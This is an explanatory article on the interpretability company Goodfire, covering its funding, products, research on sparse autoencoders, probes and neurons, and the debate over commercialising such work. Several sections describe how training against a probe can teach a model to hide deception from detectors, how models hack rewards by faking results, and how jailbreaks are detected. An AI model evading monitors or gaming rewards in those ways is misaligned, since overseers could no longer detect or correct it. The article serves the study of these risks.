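# Goodfire and the debate over commercializing interpretability research

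## What is Goodfire, who funds it and what does it make?

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies how neural networks work internally and sells tools and services based on that research. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024, and by February 2026 it had raised $207 million and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion. Those are unusually large sums for interpretability, a field that until recently consisted of academics, a few nonprofits and small teams inside the large AI labs. Many researchers entered the field hoping to help people keep control of advanced AI, and there is now a dispute over whether a business is a good place to do such work.

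### Looking inside a model

Developers build a language model by feeding it text while a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the output is good. They don't write the rules the model follows, and they can read all of those numbers and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the network, rather than only testing its output. Most of Goodfire's work is in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey McGrath co-wrote with many others.

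Mark Bissell, who works at Goodfire, showed an audience of software engineers a small failure in a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download (*Why you should care about AI interpretability*, 2025). He gave the model his email address and instructed it never to reveal the address. The model replied that it would keep the address confidential, then printed it when he asked for it. A developer who sees only this exchange can reword the instruction and try again, but the new wording may well break something else.

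As Llama processes the conversation, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which it recomputes at every layer. The activations at the word "confidential" hold what the model has computed so far about the word and its context. A single activation is hard to interpret because it helps represent many unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise. At the word "confidential", Bissell found features for professionalism, taking matters seriously, and discussions of sensitive and protected information.

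To find features in the first place, Goodfire has mostly relied on the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and smaller network. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations. The SAE takes one saved list, x, and computes a strength fᵢ for each of many thousands of candidate features. Strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero. Each feature also has its own fixed pattern of numbers, dᵢ, and the SAE tries to rebuild x by adding up the patterns in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the SAE so as to make this quantity small:

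‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, weighted by the constant λ. An SAE that must rebuild activations accurately from only a few patterns does best when those patterns match things that recur in the model's processing, which people can often name. Goodfire has another language model write the names, as Goodfire's Bissell and its head of product, Myra Deng, explained in a February 2026 Latent Space interview, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. These names are guesses about what the patterns represent, and they can be wrong.

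A developer who already knows what to look for can skip the SAE and train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates one property from the activations. For the leaked address, the developer would record the model's activations on texts with and without email addresses, then fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high when an address is present. The probe can then run alongside the model and flag an address before it reaches anyone. Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, uses a detector of this general kind to stop customers' personal data from passing to outside providers. The detector had to work in English and Japanese, and Goodfire had to train it on invented data because it could not use real customers' details. Such a detector takes little compute, since it does not need a second large model to read every message. Deng and Bissell told Latent Space that classifiers trained on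 raw activations sometimes beat SAE features at spotting personal data, harmful intent and made-up facts, even though Goodfire had built its first product on SAEs.

Steering changes the activations. Once a researcher has identified a feature's pattern, software can strengthen or weaken it while the model is producing its answer. Bissell raised the sensitive-information feature to about 60% above its normal level and asked for the email address again, and this time the model refused. One refusal in a live demonstration is good evidence that the feature was involved in the behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that the model would withhold the address if someone asked in a cleverer way.

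### Founders and money

Before Goodfire, Ho founded RippleMatch, a company that uses AI to match job seekers with employers. Balsam was its founding engineer and later ran its platform and machine learning teams. McGrath had been a senior scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and co-founded its interpretability team. In 2023, Ho argued on the online forum LessWrong that for-profit companies could expand safety work faster than nonprofits. The three set up Goodfire as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) gives that purpose as advancing "humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems".

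Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round, usually a startup's first outside funding, on 15 August 2024. The venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons and several smaller funds joined. Goodfire spent the money on hiring and soon had some of the best-known people in the field, including Lee Sharkey, who did early work on SAEs for language models and co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, and Nick Cammarata, who helped start OpenAI's interpretability team.

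Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A, led by Menlo, on 17 April 2025. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Lightspeed, B Capital and the AI developer Anthropic among the other investors. Goodfire's largest round, a $150 million Series B, followed on 5 February 2026 and valued the company at $1.25 billion. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, B Capital led the round, and Menlo, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others also invested. Goodfire had a little over 40 employees at the time. The company is probably worth a good deal more now, because The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 on takeover talks, which ended without a deal.

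Anthropic bought a direct stake in Goodfire in the Series A. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the frontier labs, the handful of firms that train the most capable AI. It also has a large interpretability team of its own. Neither Menlo nor Goodfire gave the size of the stake when they announced the round. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mechanistic interpretability was "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors in the Series B, though its list was not complete.

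Goodfire also has an older, looser connection to Anthropic through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund for AI startups that Menlo Ventures and Anthropic launched in July 2024. Goodfire was one of the fund's first investments, in the seed round. The fund's capital is Menlo's, although Menlo writes of leading the fund together with Anthropic. A report carried by CryptoRank at the time of the launch described Menlo as the sole investor and said that Anthropic had no share in the fund's economics. Anthropic contributes in kind. According to its announcement, startups in the fund get $25,000 of credit for its models and access to its products and research. Anthropic executives also take part in quarterly demo days.

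Menlo is arguably the more important of the two. It has invested in every Goodfire round, and its partner Deedy Das joined the board when it led the Series A. Menlo is also a major investor in Anthropic, so a Goodfire board member works for a firm with a financial interest in a frontier lab.

### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire launched its first product, Ember, on 23 December 2024. Ember was an API, a service that customers' software could call over the internet. Goodfire ran two sizes of Llama on its servers and had trained an SAE for each. A customer could send in text, see which features were active at each word of the reply, and turn them up or down. Finding the right feature among thousands is hard, so customers could describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt, and a tool called Auto Steer would choose the features and their strengths. In an example from SiliconANGLE's *AI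 interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025), an engineer who wanted a pun in every answer only had to ask for puns.

At the launch, Goodfire was most enthusiastic about a use closer to safety: countering jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Ember could detect the pattern of activations that these attempts produce and then turn up the feature associated with refusing. Customers could also build classifiers out of features. One of Goodfire's examples sorted financial text by sentiment using only three features, for partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion. Its 75% accuracy is not impressive, but anyone can see what the classifier bases its answer on. The early users were Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, a company that attacks AI models to find their weak points.

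Ember could serve only models whose weights are public, because its method needs a model's activations and the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT do not share those. Goodfire also gave away some of the underlying technology. It released its SAEs for the two Llama models in January 2025 and, in April, two for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

Ember is no longer on sale. Goodfire called it the company's flagship when it announced the Series A. Ten months later, in February 2026, it deprecated the API and the demonstration interface, according to an updated write-up of Bissell's talk. An offshoot that let people paint pictures by placing an image model's features on a canvas is also gone. Goodfire's *Customer Stories*, which describes its current work for clients, does not mention Ember.

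By then much of Goodfire's work had moved to models that its partners had built, many of them in science. The best-known case is Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained on DNA instead of text. Goodfire looked for features in Evo 2 much as it had in Llama, and found some that match things biologists already knew, such as which stretches of DNA code for proteins. It hopes other features will match things biologists do not know yet. Goodfire has pursued this with Prima Mente, whose model it searched for signs of Alzheimer's disease, and with the Mayo Clinic and the materials company Radical AI. It also counts Microsoft among its partners. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models from within the company.

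Goodfire's current product, Silico, began as the software its own researchers used. It is a workspace for people who train or adapt models, with an AI agent that plans experiments on a model's internals, runs them and reports the results. A customer might use it to check whether a medical model bases its predictions on biology or on an accidental pattern in the data, and change the training if it's the latter. Individual researchers can download a version for Mac computers, while companies can install Silico on their own machines, according to the research firm Verdantix. Companies pay $1,000 a month for each user, according to Balsam's interviewer in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Projects in which Goodfire's engineers work directly with a client can easily cost a million dollars or more. Goodfire also plans special prices and grants for AI safety researchers.

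Ember changed how a finished model behaved while it was running, without changing the model itself. Silico, by contrast, lets customers use what they find to decide what a model learns, an approach Goodfire calls intentional design. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire tells prospective customers, "The same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable."

Both sides of the dispute over Goodfire could quote that sentence. The company's leaders argue that customers bring in money and hard practical problems, which speed up the science needed to make powerful AI safe. Their critics, many of whom write on LessWrong, worry that the tools will mostly be used to make AI more powerful. Some also fear that a model trained against the instruments meant to check it may learn to evade them, for example by leaking email addresses in a way that a probe no longer detects.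 And a company that depends on its customers and investors may end up studying what they want to know, whether or not it is relevant to safety.

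## Why do its leaders think selling products speeds up the research?

Ho argued for a company like Goodfire before he started one. He left RippleMatch in 2023 because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and on 14 December he posted a list of business ideas on LessWrong, titled *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One idea was "Interpretability software", which would speed up researchers' work. Companies that needed to explain what their models were doing could also buy it.

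Ho's main argument was that a nonprofit can grow only as fast as its donors allow, while a company can raise venture capital, which is far more plentiful than philanthropic money for AI safety. He also thought that companies would attract different people to the problem. He conceded that any one venture-backed company will probably fail.

Investors need to see a market, and Ho thought there would be a big one. He guessed that risk and compliance would take a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending, by analogy with finance and cybersecurity. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on AI, that would be between $50 billion and $90 billion. A startup could begin with the problems customers have today and be well placed to work on more dangerous systems later.

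That last step is the most doubtful. A firm can get good at stopping chatbots from leaking email addresses without learning how to catch a model that deceives its developers. Ho's answer was to choose a business that earns money from the same work that serves its mission. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned in the comments that profit incentives are hard to resist.

So far Ho has been right about the money. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), he guessed that fewer than 150 people worked full time on interpretability. Within a year Goodfire alone had more than 40 employees, though not all of them do research. He has been less right about compliance. A compliance department might buy Rakuten's personal-data detector, but Silico is for people who build models, and many of Goodfire's partners want scientific discoveries. Goodfire can still spend their money on research,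 but many of them are not paying for safety in particular, as Ho originally argued customers would.

Goodfire's leaders have since added two arguments. One is that practical work shows researchers which methods work. When it announced its Series B, Goodfire wrote that its work on alignment would benefit from "empirical feedback from working on real models and applications". Its researchers use the same platform as its customers, so they should find out quickly when a tool that did well in a paper fails on a customer's model. The other is that an independent firm can study many labs' models, and scientific models as well as chatbots, while a lab's own interpretability team mostly studies that lab's models. Ho made this case in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* (2025), where he also predicted that researchers would fully decode neural networks by 2028.

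### Genomes and training data

Ho thinks scientific models are an especially good place to test interpretability methods. If a researcher finds a feature in Llama that seems to stand for professionalism, there is no independent list of Llama's concepts to check it against. Biologists already know a lot about what is in a genome, so they can check what researchers find in a model of DNA. For example, Goodfire found that it could work out a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a DNA model. Biologists had drawn that tree by other means, so they could check the answer.

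This is good evidence that the methods pick up something real in Evo 2, but it isn't new biology. When Goodfire announced its Series A, Arc Institute co-founder Patrick Hsu said the company's tools had helped extract "novel biological concepts" from the model, but he did not name any.

Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease comes closer to a discovery. Prima Mente had built a model that predicts the disease from cell-free DNA, which is loose fragments of DNA circulating in the blood. Goodfire found that the model based its predictions on the length of the fragments, as Balsam and McGrath discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). The company calls this a new class of biomarkers and the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. It will matter to doctors only if fragment length also predicts Alzheimer's in new groups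 of patients. Still, a commercial partnership produced a specific claim about human biology that other scientists can test.

A project more directly relevant to safety looked at how a developer can find out which training examples taught a model to misbehave. It used Olmo 3, a language model from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Late in training, developers often show a model prompts with two responses each, one labelled as better, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the better one. Olmo's dataset has hundreds of thousands of these pairs, far too many for anyone to read carefully.

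This training improved Olmo overall but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when a user asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. According to Ai2's *How Goodfire used Ai2’s open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (2026), Goodfire traced part of the increase to pairs in which the response labelled better went along with a harmful request and the other discouraged an answer, which in effect trained Olmo to comply. Goodfire then tested changes aimed at those examples to see if they could reduce harmful compliance while keeping the other improvements.

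Goodfire's method also predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours a dataset will strengthen. It correctly predicted that training would make Olmo more likely to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Ordinary tests find only the problems that someone has thought of, and nobody would have thought to test for this one. It therefore shows the method's value better than the harmful requests do, since developers already check for those.

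The Olmo project supports Ho's argument about independence, since Goodfire used its tools on another organisation's model and found something useful. It gives less support to the argument about customers. Goodfire could do the work because Ai2 publishes the training pairs, the recipes and versions of the model saved during training, all of which a university group could also download. Leon Bergen, one of the main authors, is a Goodfire researcher and an associate professor at the University of California, San Diego.

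### SAEs against simpler probes

Goodfire built Ember on SAEs, so it had good reason to want them to work. Many researchers hoped that SAE features would make better detectors than ordinary probes, because features that match the concepts a model uses might still work on unfamiliar inputs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing detectors for harmful intent on kinds of user messages that were missing from the training examples. Simple probes on the raw activations did better than detectors built from SAE features, and the team moved most of its effort away from SAEs.

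Goodfire came to a similar view through its own applied work, as Deng and Bissell acknowledged when they said that raw activations sometimes beat SAE features. Rakuten's detector, which was trained on synthetic data but meant for real messages, is a hard case of the problem DeepMind had studied. A customer with that problem will not care which method is more elegant, and Goodfire's leaders say this kind of pressure is good for research. But DeepMind's team faced the same pressure without a customer, just by choosing a practical task and comparing SAEs with the simplest alternative.

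The case against SAEs has grown since then. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a 2026 paper on another route to interpretability, cites four studies of their limitations and adds that they take a lot of compute, because researchers have to train one for every layer they want to examine. The usual measures of an SAE's quality can also look similar whether the network it studies is trained or has random weights and has learned nothing. A good score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect what a model has learned.

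McGrath raised a further objection to SAEs on The Cognitive Revolution. Language models seem to represent numbers along a helix, a spring-shaped curve, and each SAE feature picks out only one patch of it. A feature for "about five", for example, is strongest at five and weaker at four and six. A researcher who sees only the features may never notice the helix, which explains how the model adds. Models also tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but an SAE might give each day its own feature, with nothing to show that Tuesday follows Monday. If a developer wanted to change how the model handles all the days but adjusted only the Monday feature, the other six would stay the same.

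Goodfire has changed its methods accordingly. It used a probe in its February 2026 work on reducing the number of false statements a language model makes. SAEs are still useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, as with Evo 2, because a probe needs labelled examples of its target. For a known target such as personal data, a probe is cheaper and usually the better choice.

### Are neurons readable after all?

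In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked at OpenAI in the field's early days before joining Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that much of the field had gone in the wrong direction. The essay is about neurons, the small units inside a network that each output a single number. Early researchers tried to read neurons one at a time and found that many responded to things with no obvious connection. The most famous, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers developed SAEs for language models largely to separate those concepts, and Ho told Sequoia in 2025 that the field had mostly solved the problem.

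Cammarata thinks it was mostly a different problem. He argues that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both. At first he could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He then retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. He suggests that many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started out detecting one thing and expanded from there. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

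Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. He calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron's response its "poles", and estimates that in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by their most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says his percentages depend on what a person counts as one job.

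A more formal study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), followed on 10 November and examined a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. So most of these neurons' effect on a given prediction comes from a small number of strong activations.

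Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is rarely related to a given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron's output and replaced it with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions clearly contain information about what neurons do, but they leave a good deal out.

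By then other researchers had already begun to criticize the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting (2026), describes three of their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The November study answers his first criticism, at least for one model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic picture.

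Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not much change the overall picture of interpretability.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides a check from outside the large labs. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fits Goodfire's account. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token, which anyone explaining a single prediction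 would have to examine, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's headline figure flatters the model. Qwen3.6 has one expert that runs on every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Once those neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

The choice of texts may matter more for safety than the exact percentage, because a 2.9% rise in loss is an average, and a model can do well on average while going badly wrong on rare inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying its methods on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These requests are reasonable, because people want to look inside models largely to catch behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

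Customers had little to do with any of this. Cammarata studied an old image model and language models that anyone can download, and he needed time, computing power and a salary. That fits Ho's original argument about money much better than the later one about feedback from users. Goodfire deserves credit for publishing an essay that undercuts the reasoning behind its first product, although it had stopped selling Ember by then.

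### Could others have done the same work?

A year before Goodfire's study came out, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had also returned to neurons. It showed that researchers could trace a model's behaviour through small sets of neurons about as well as through SAE features. inneratom-ai credits that work as foundational. Researchers were also extracting knowledge from scientific models before Goodfire. McGrath recalls in *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* (2026) that he worked on learning from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, while at DeepMind. The researchers found new chess concepts in the system and taught them to a grandmaster.

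An organisation also doesn't have to be a business to get access to closed models. OpenAI chose Goodfire for its embedded assessments alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and the last two are nonprofits. Goodfire could also lose its independence if a lab bought it. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026). If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the startup would have become another interpretability team inside a lab.

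Even so, Goodfire's work might not have happened without the company. It has published a great deal in two years, and researchers who work together with plenty of computing power may well get more done than the same people would apart, though nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. McGrath, Sharkey and Cammarata were all established in the field before they joined, so some of Goodfire's output probably replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Ho and Balsam are stronger examples of what a company can add, because they came from recruiting software and might otherwise never have worked on interpretability.

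## Could its tools make AI more capable, or harder to check?

People who worry about Goodfire's tools have two outcomes in mind, and a technique could easily cause one without the other. The first is that the tools work well and developers use them to build stronger models. The second is that developers train models against the tools until the tools no longer detect anything, and nobody notices.

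### Stronger models

The worry that interpretability research could make AI more capable is older than Goodfire. In 2023, LessWrong users debated whether researchers should publish it at all. Someone who knows how a network does something may be able to design one that does it better, and anyone can read a published paper, including people who care only about performance.

In his 2023 post, written before he started Goodfire, Ho said that advancing safety without also advancing capabilities "is hard", and that he preferred advancing both to advancing capabilities alone. This assumes other companies will advance capabilities whatever Goodfire does. They probably will, but the same argument could be used to justify almost any capabilities work that includes a little safety work, so it matters how much Goodfire contributes to each.

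In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (5 February 2026), McGrath predicts that using interpretability during training will let models learn more from less feedback and give developers a "dramatically better return to scale". If he is right, a developer could get a better model from the same computing power, which would be a capability gain. He was more modest on LessWrong that month, where he said that some techniques Goodfire might sell would help alignment and bring a "small but bounded capabilities uplift". One of his examples was reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

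Goodfire has measured this in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which applied reinforcement learning to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google, using about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Long factual answers are harder to score than maths answers, which a program can mark instantly. Gemma's answers contained about 64 checkable claims each, and checking those takes a person or a large model with web search.

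The researchers did the expensive checking once. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more powerful Google model, look up Gemma's claims and label them, then trained probes to predict the labels from Gemma's activations. This can work because a model's activations often contain signs that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently.

In the finished system, one probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. In an example the researchers chose, Gemma wrote that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion, then corrected the number to seven. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores are the main part of the reward. Scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with the probes and would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini.

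The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on new prompts, but most of that improvement depends on running the probes alongside the model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the rest of Gemma's answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. Adding the probes and corrections to the original Gemma, without extra training, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

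This is partly a capability gain, since a model that gets fewer facts wrong is more useful and customers will pay more for it. It is also a modest safety gain, because the model admits more of its mistakes. The training didn't make Gemma better in general. The trained model scored within a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and two points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Goodfire's changes to Olmo's training data were similar in this respect, since Ai2 says they kept the capability gains from ordinary training and doesn't mention any further gains.

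The method may matter more than the result, because developers lack cheap rewards for tasks that a program can't grade, and Goodfire has shown one way to make them from a model's own activations. Prasad and colleagues next want to try it on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on making code and reasoning shorter without making them worse. Shorter code and reasoning would make models cheaper to run and have little to do with safety.

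Many uses will be hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind counts preventing reward hacking as both. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. Nanda's reason is that a model that stops cheating is more trustworthy and gets more done.

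He also thinks pure capabilities work would probably do less damage than safety work to people's ability to check models. Using a model's activations to teach it to write tidier code has little effect on how it represents deception, but a company that uses them to teach honesty is training directly on what it will later need to detect.

### How a detector stops working

Suppose a developer has a probe that usually fires when a model is deceiving someone. The probe is a useful check as long as it plays no part in training. If the developer then trains the model by rewarding low probe scores, the score can fall in two ways. The model can deceive people less, or its activations can change so that the probe no longer detects its deception. Training rewards both changes equally and will tend to produce whichever is easier to reach. The score ends up low either way, so the developer can't tell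 which one happened.

Many people on LessWrong call training on a model's activations "the most forbidden technique". A commenter under Nanda's post explained why activations seem to need more protection than a model's answers. Developers who train on the answers can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can still check the activations. If they train on the activations, they have nothing deeper to check. McGrath accepts that simple versions of the technique fail in this way. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that adding even a nearly perfect probe to the reward can make a model perform much worse.

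Nanda doesn't think the danger justifies a taboo. All training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle why rewarding behaviour should be fine and rewarding activations forbidden. He thinks the danger depends on how hard the stand-in is to cheat. If a model can do well at a task only by getting around the probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. But if the model can also do well honestly, cheating the probe only has to be harder than doing the task honestly. Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each of a network's weights should change.

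Researchers disagree even about which versions are most dangerous. Nanda is most worried about periodically retraining the probe while the model is still learning. Each new probe would find the activations that the last one missed, and training would keep changing them until perhaps no probe could read them. If the model is trained against one fixed probe, he expects that developers could probably build a new one that works. He is less worried when the model receives the probe's score only as a reward, because training then gets no direct information about which activations to change. A critic in the comments guessed that training by reward would instead teach the model to fool many probes at once. Nanda replied that researchers should find out by experiment.

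### What the hallucination result adds

Goodfire built a defence against evasion into its work on Gemma. The probes that score corrections read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the same text as the model in training. The reward changes only if the trained model's words change, so the model can't gain anything just by representing falsehoods differently. It could still learn to write odd phrases that fool the frozen copy. To prevent that, the original Gemma also judges whether each correction is readable and on topic.

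The defence seems to have worked. When Prasad and colleagues ran the scoring probes on the trained model's own activations, the probes identified good corrections about as well as before. The model also made almost as many factual claims per answer as the original, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. McGrath presents this as evidence that developers can use a probe in training and still rely on it afterwards.

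It is evidence for that, but not for the case that critics care about most. Because of the frozen copy, training never rewarded Gemma for changing its activations, so the probes only had to keep working through incidental changes. The probes that first find false claims had an even easier test, since they weren't part of the reward. They still missed 44% of the trained model's hallucinations, which would be far too many for a safety check on a dangerous model.

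Gemma also had little to gain from keeping its false claims. A model that learns to complete long tasks may score higher by faking a result, and if a probe penalises faking during the same training, the model scores best by faking results without setting off the probe. Nanda says a probe has to be very robust in that situation. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change their result, which Goodfire calls "only a first data point" in *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the paper.

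### Choosing what a model learns

Reducing hallucinations is an early example of intentional design. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath compares this to open-loop control, which works like a heater set to run for an hour however warm the room gets. He wants closed-loop control, which works like a thermostat. Interpretability tools would show developers what a model is about to learn from each example, so they could change it before the model learns it.

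His essay illustrates this with a text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two, Goodfire uses an SAE, which has a pattern dᵢ for each feature and gives the feature a strength fᵢ(t) at each token t. Training also produces a gradient, g(t), which describes how small changes to the activations at that token would affect the model's error. For each feature, Goodfire calculates

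aᵢ = average over t of fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If aᵢ is far from zero, the text has a strong effect on that feature. In the example, the features include maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", neither of which anyone meant to teach.

A developer could then keep the maths and leave out the pirate speech. McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the pirate features' part of the gradient, fails. The training text is still full of pirate speech, so the model can still reduce its error by learning it, and does so using a different representation. This is the evasion that critics fear, in a harmless form. McGrath says other algorithms avoid the problem, though he calls his way of splitting the gradient "somewhat hacky" and says that current techniques handle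 only fairly simple behaviour.

Developers could also solve the pirate problem by writing maths examples in plain English. But they often don't know what unwanted lessons their data contain. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too. McGrath hopes that a second language model, following a written constitution, will eventually check every training example and decide which lessons the model being trained should keep. Nanda also thinks that, in training, interpretability will be most useful for controlling how far a lesson spreads.

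In a LessWrong thread about the essay, one commenter argued that none of this removes the danger. Choosing which components of an update to apply would work only if developers could identify and correctly interpret all of them. Because they can't, the commenter argued, the training pressure shifts to the components that nobody understands. A developer might block every feature labelled "pirate", only for the pirate speech to move to features with misleading labels or to parts of the network that the SAE doesn't capture.

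How serious this is depends partly on how much of a model people can read, and Cammarata and his critics disagree about that. Even the best evidence on Goodfire's side leaves much unexplained, because the neuron descriptions in its November study were far from complete. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the labs knows whether the same methods work on closed models, whose designs are secret.

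The objection is too strong as a general rule, because developers don't need to understand every component if the lesson they want is easier to learn than a disguised version of the one they don't want. But they do need to be able to tell which one the model learned. With pirate speech, they can read the output. A model that has learned to hide its deception might pass every test, so developers would need a detector that they had kept out of training.

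### McGrath's condition

McGrath's essay came out the same day Goodfire announced its Series B, and LessWrong users soon began discussing what the company would do with the money. One critic said Goodfire's "whole value proposition" was to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement, and guessed that this would make interpretability harder overall.

McGrath replied that he would endorse the technique in a risky situation such as a frontier training run only if researchers found a strong solution to what he called the "train/test issue". Developers would have to keep some detectors out of training and have good reason to think those detectors still worked afterwards. In his essay, he suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run on every example, so developers could use SAEs and similar methods there. They test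 a finished model much less often, so they can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model's internals, or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

This would be a safeguard only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all fail at once on a model that doesn't fit it. He is more optimistic about oracles and agents because they can pick up more complicated patterns, but he says that every solution, including his own, is hypothetical and needs a lot of testing.

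McGrath also pledged that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that builds its own successors. He was surprised that he needed to say so. According to his essay, the company's scientific goals require only tools for understanding specialised models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The pledge covers what Goodfire builds, but doesn't stop customers from using its methods for other purposes.

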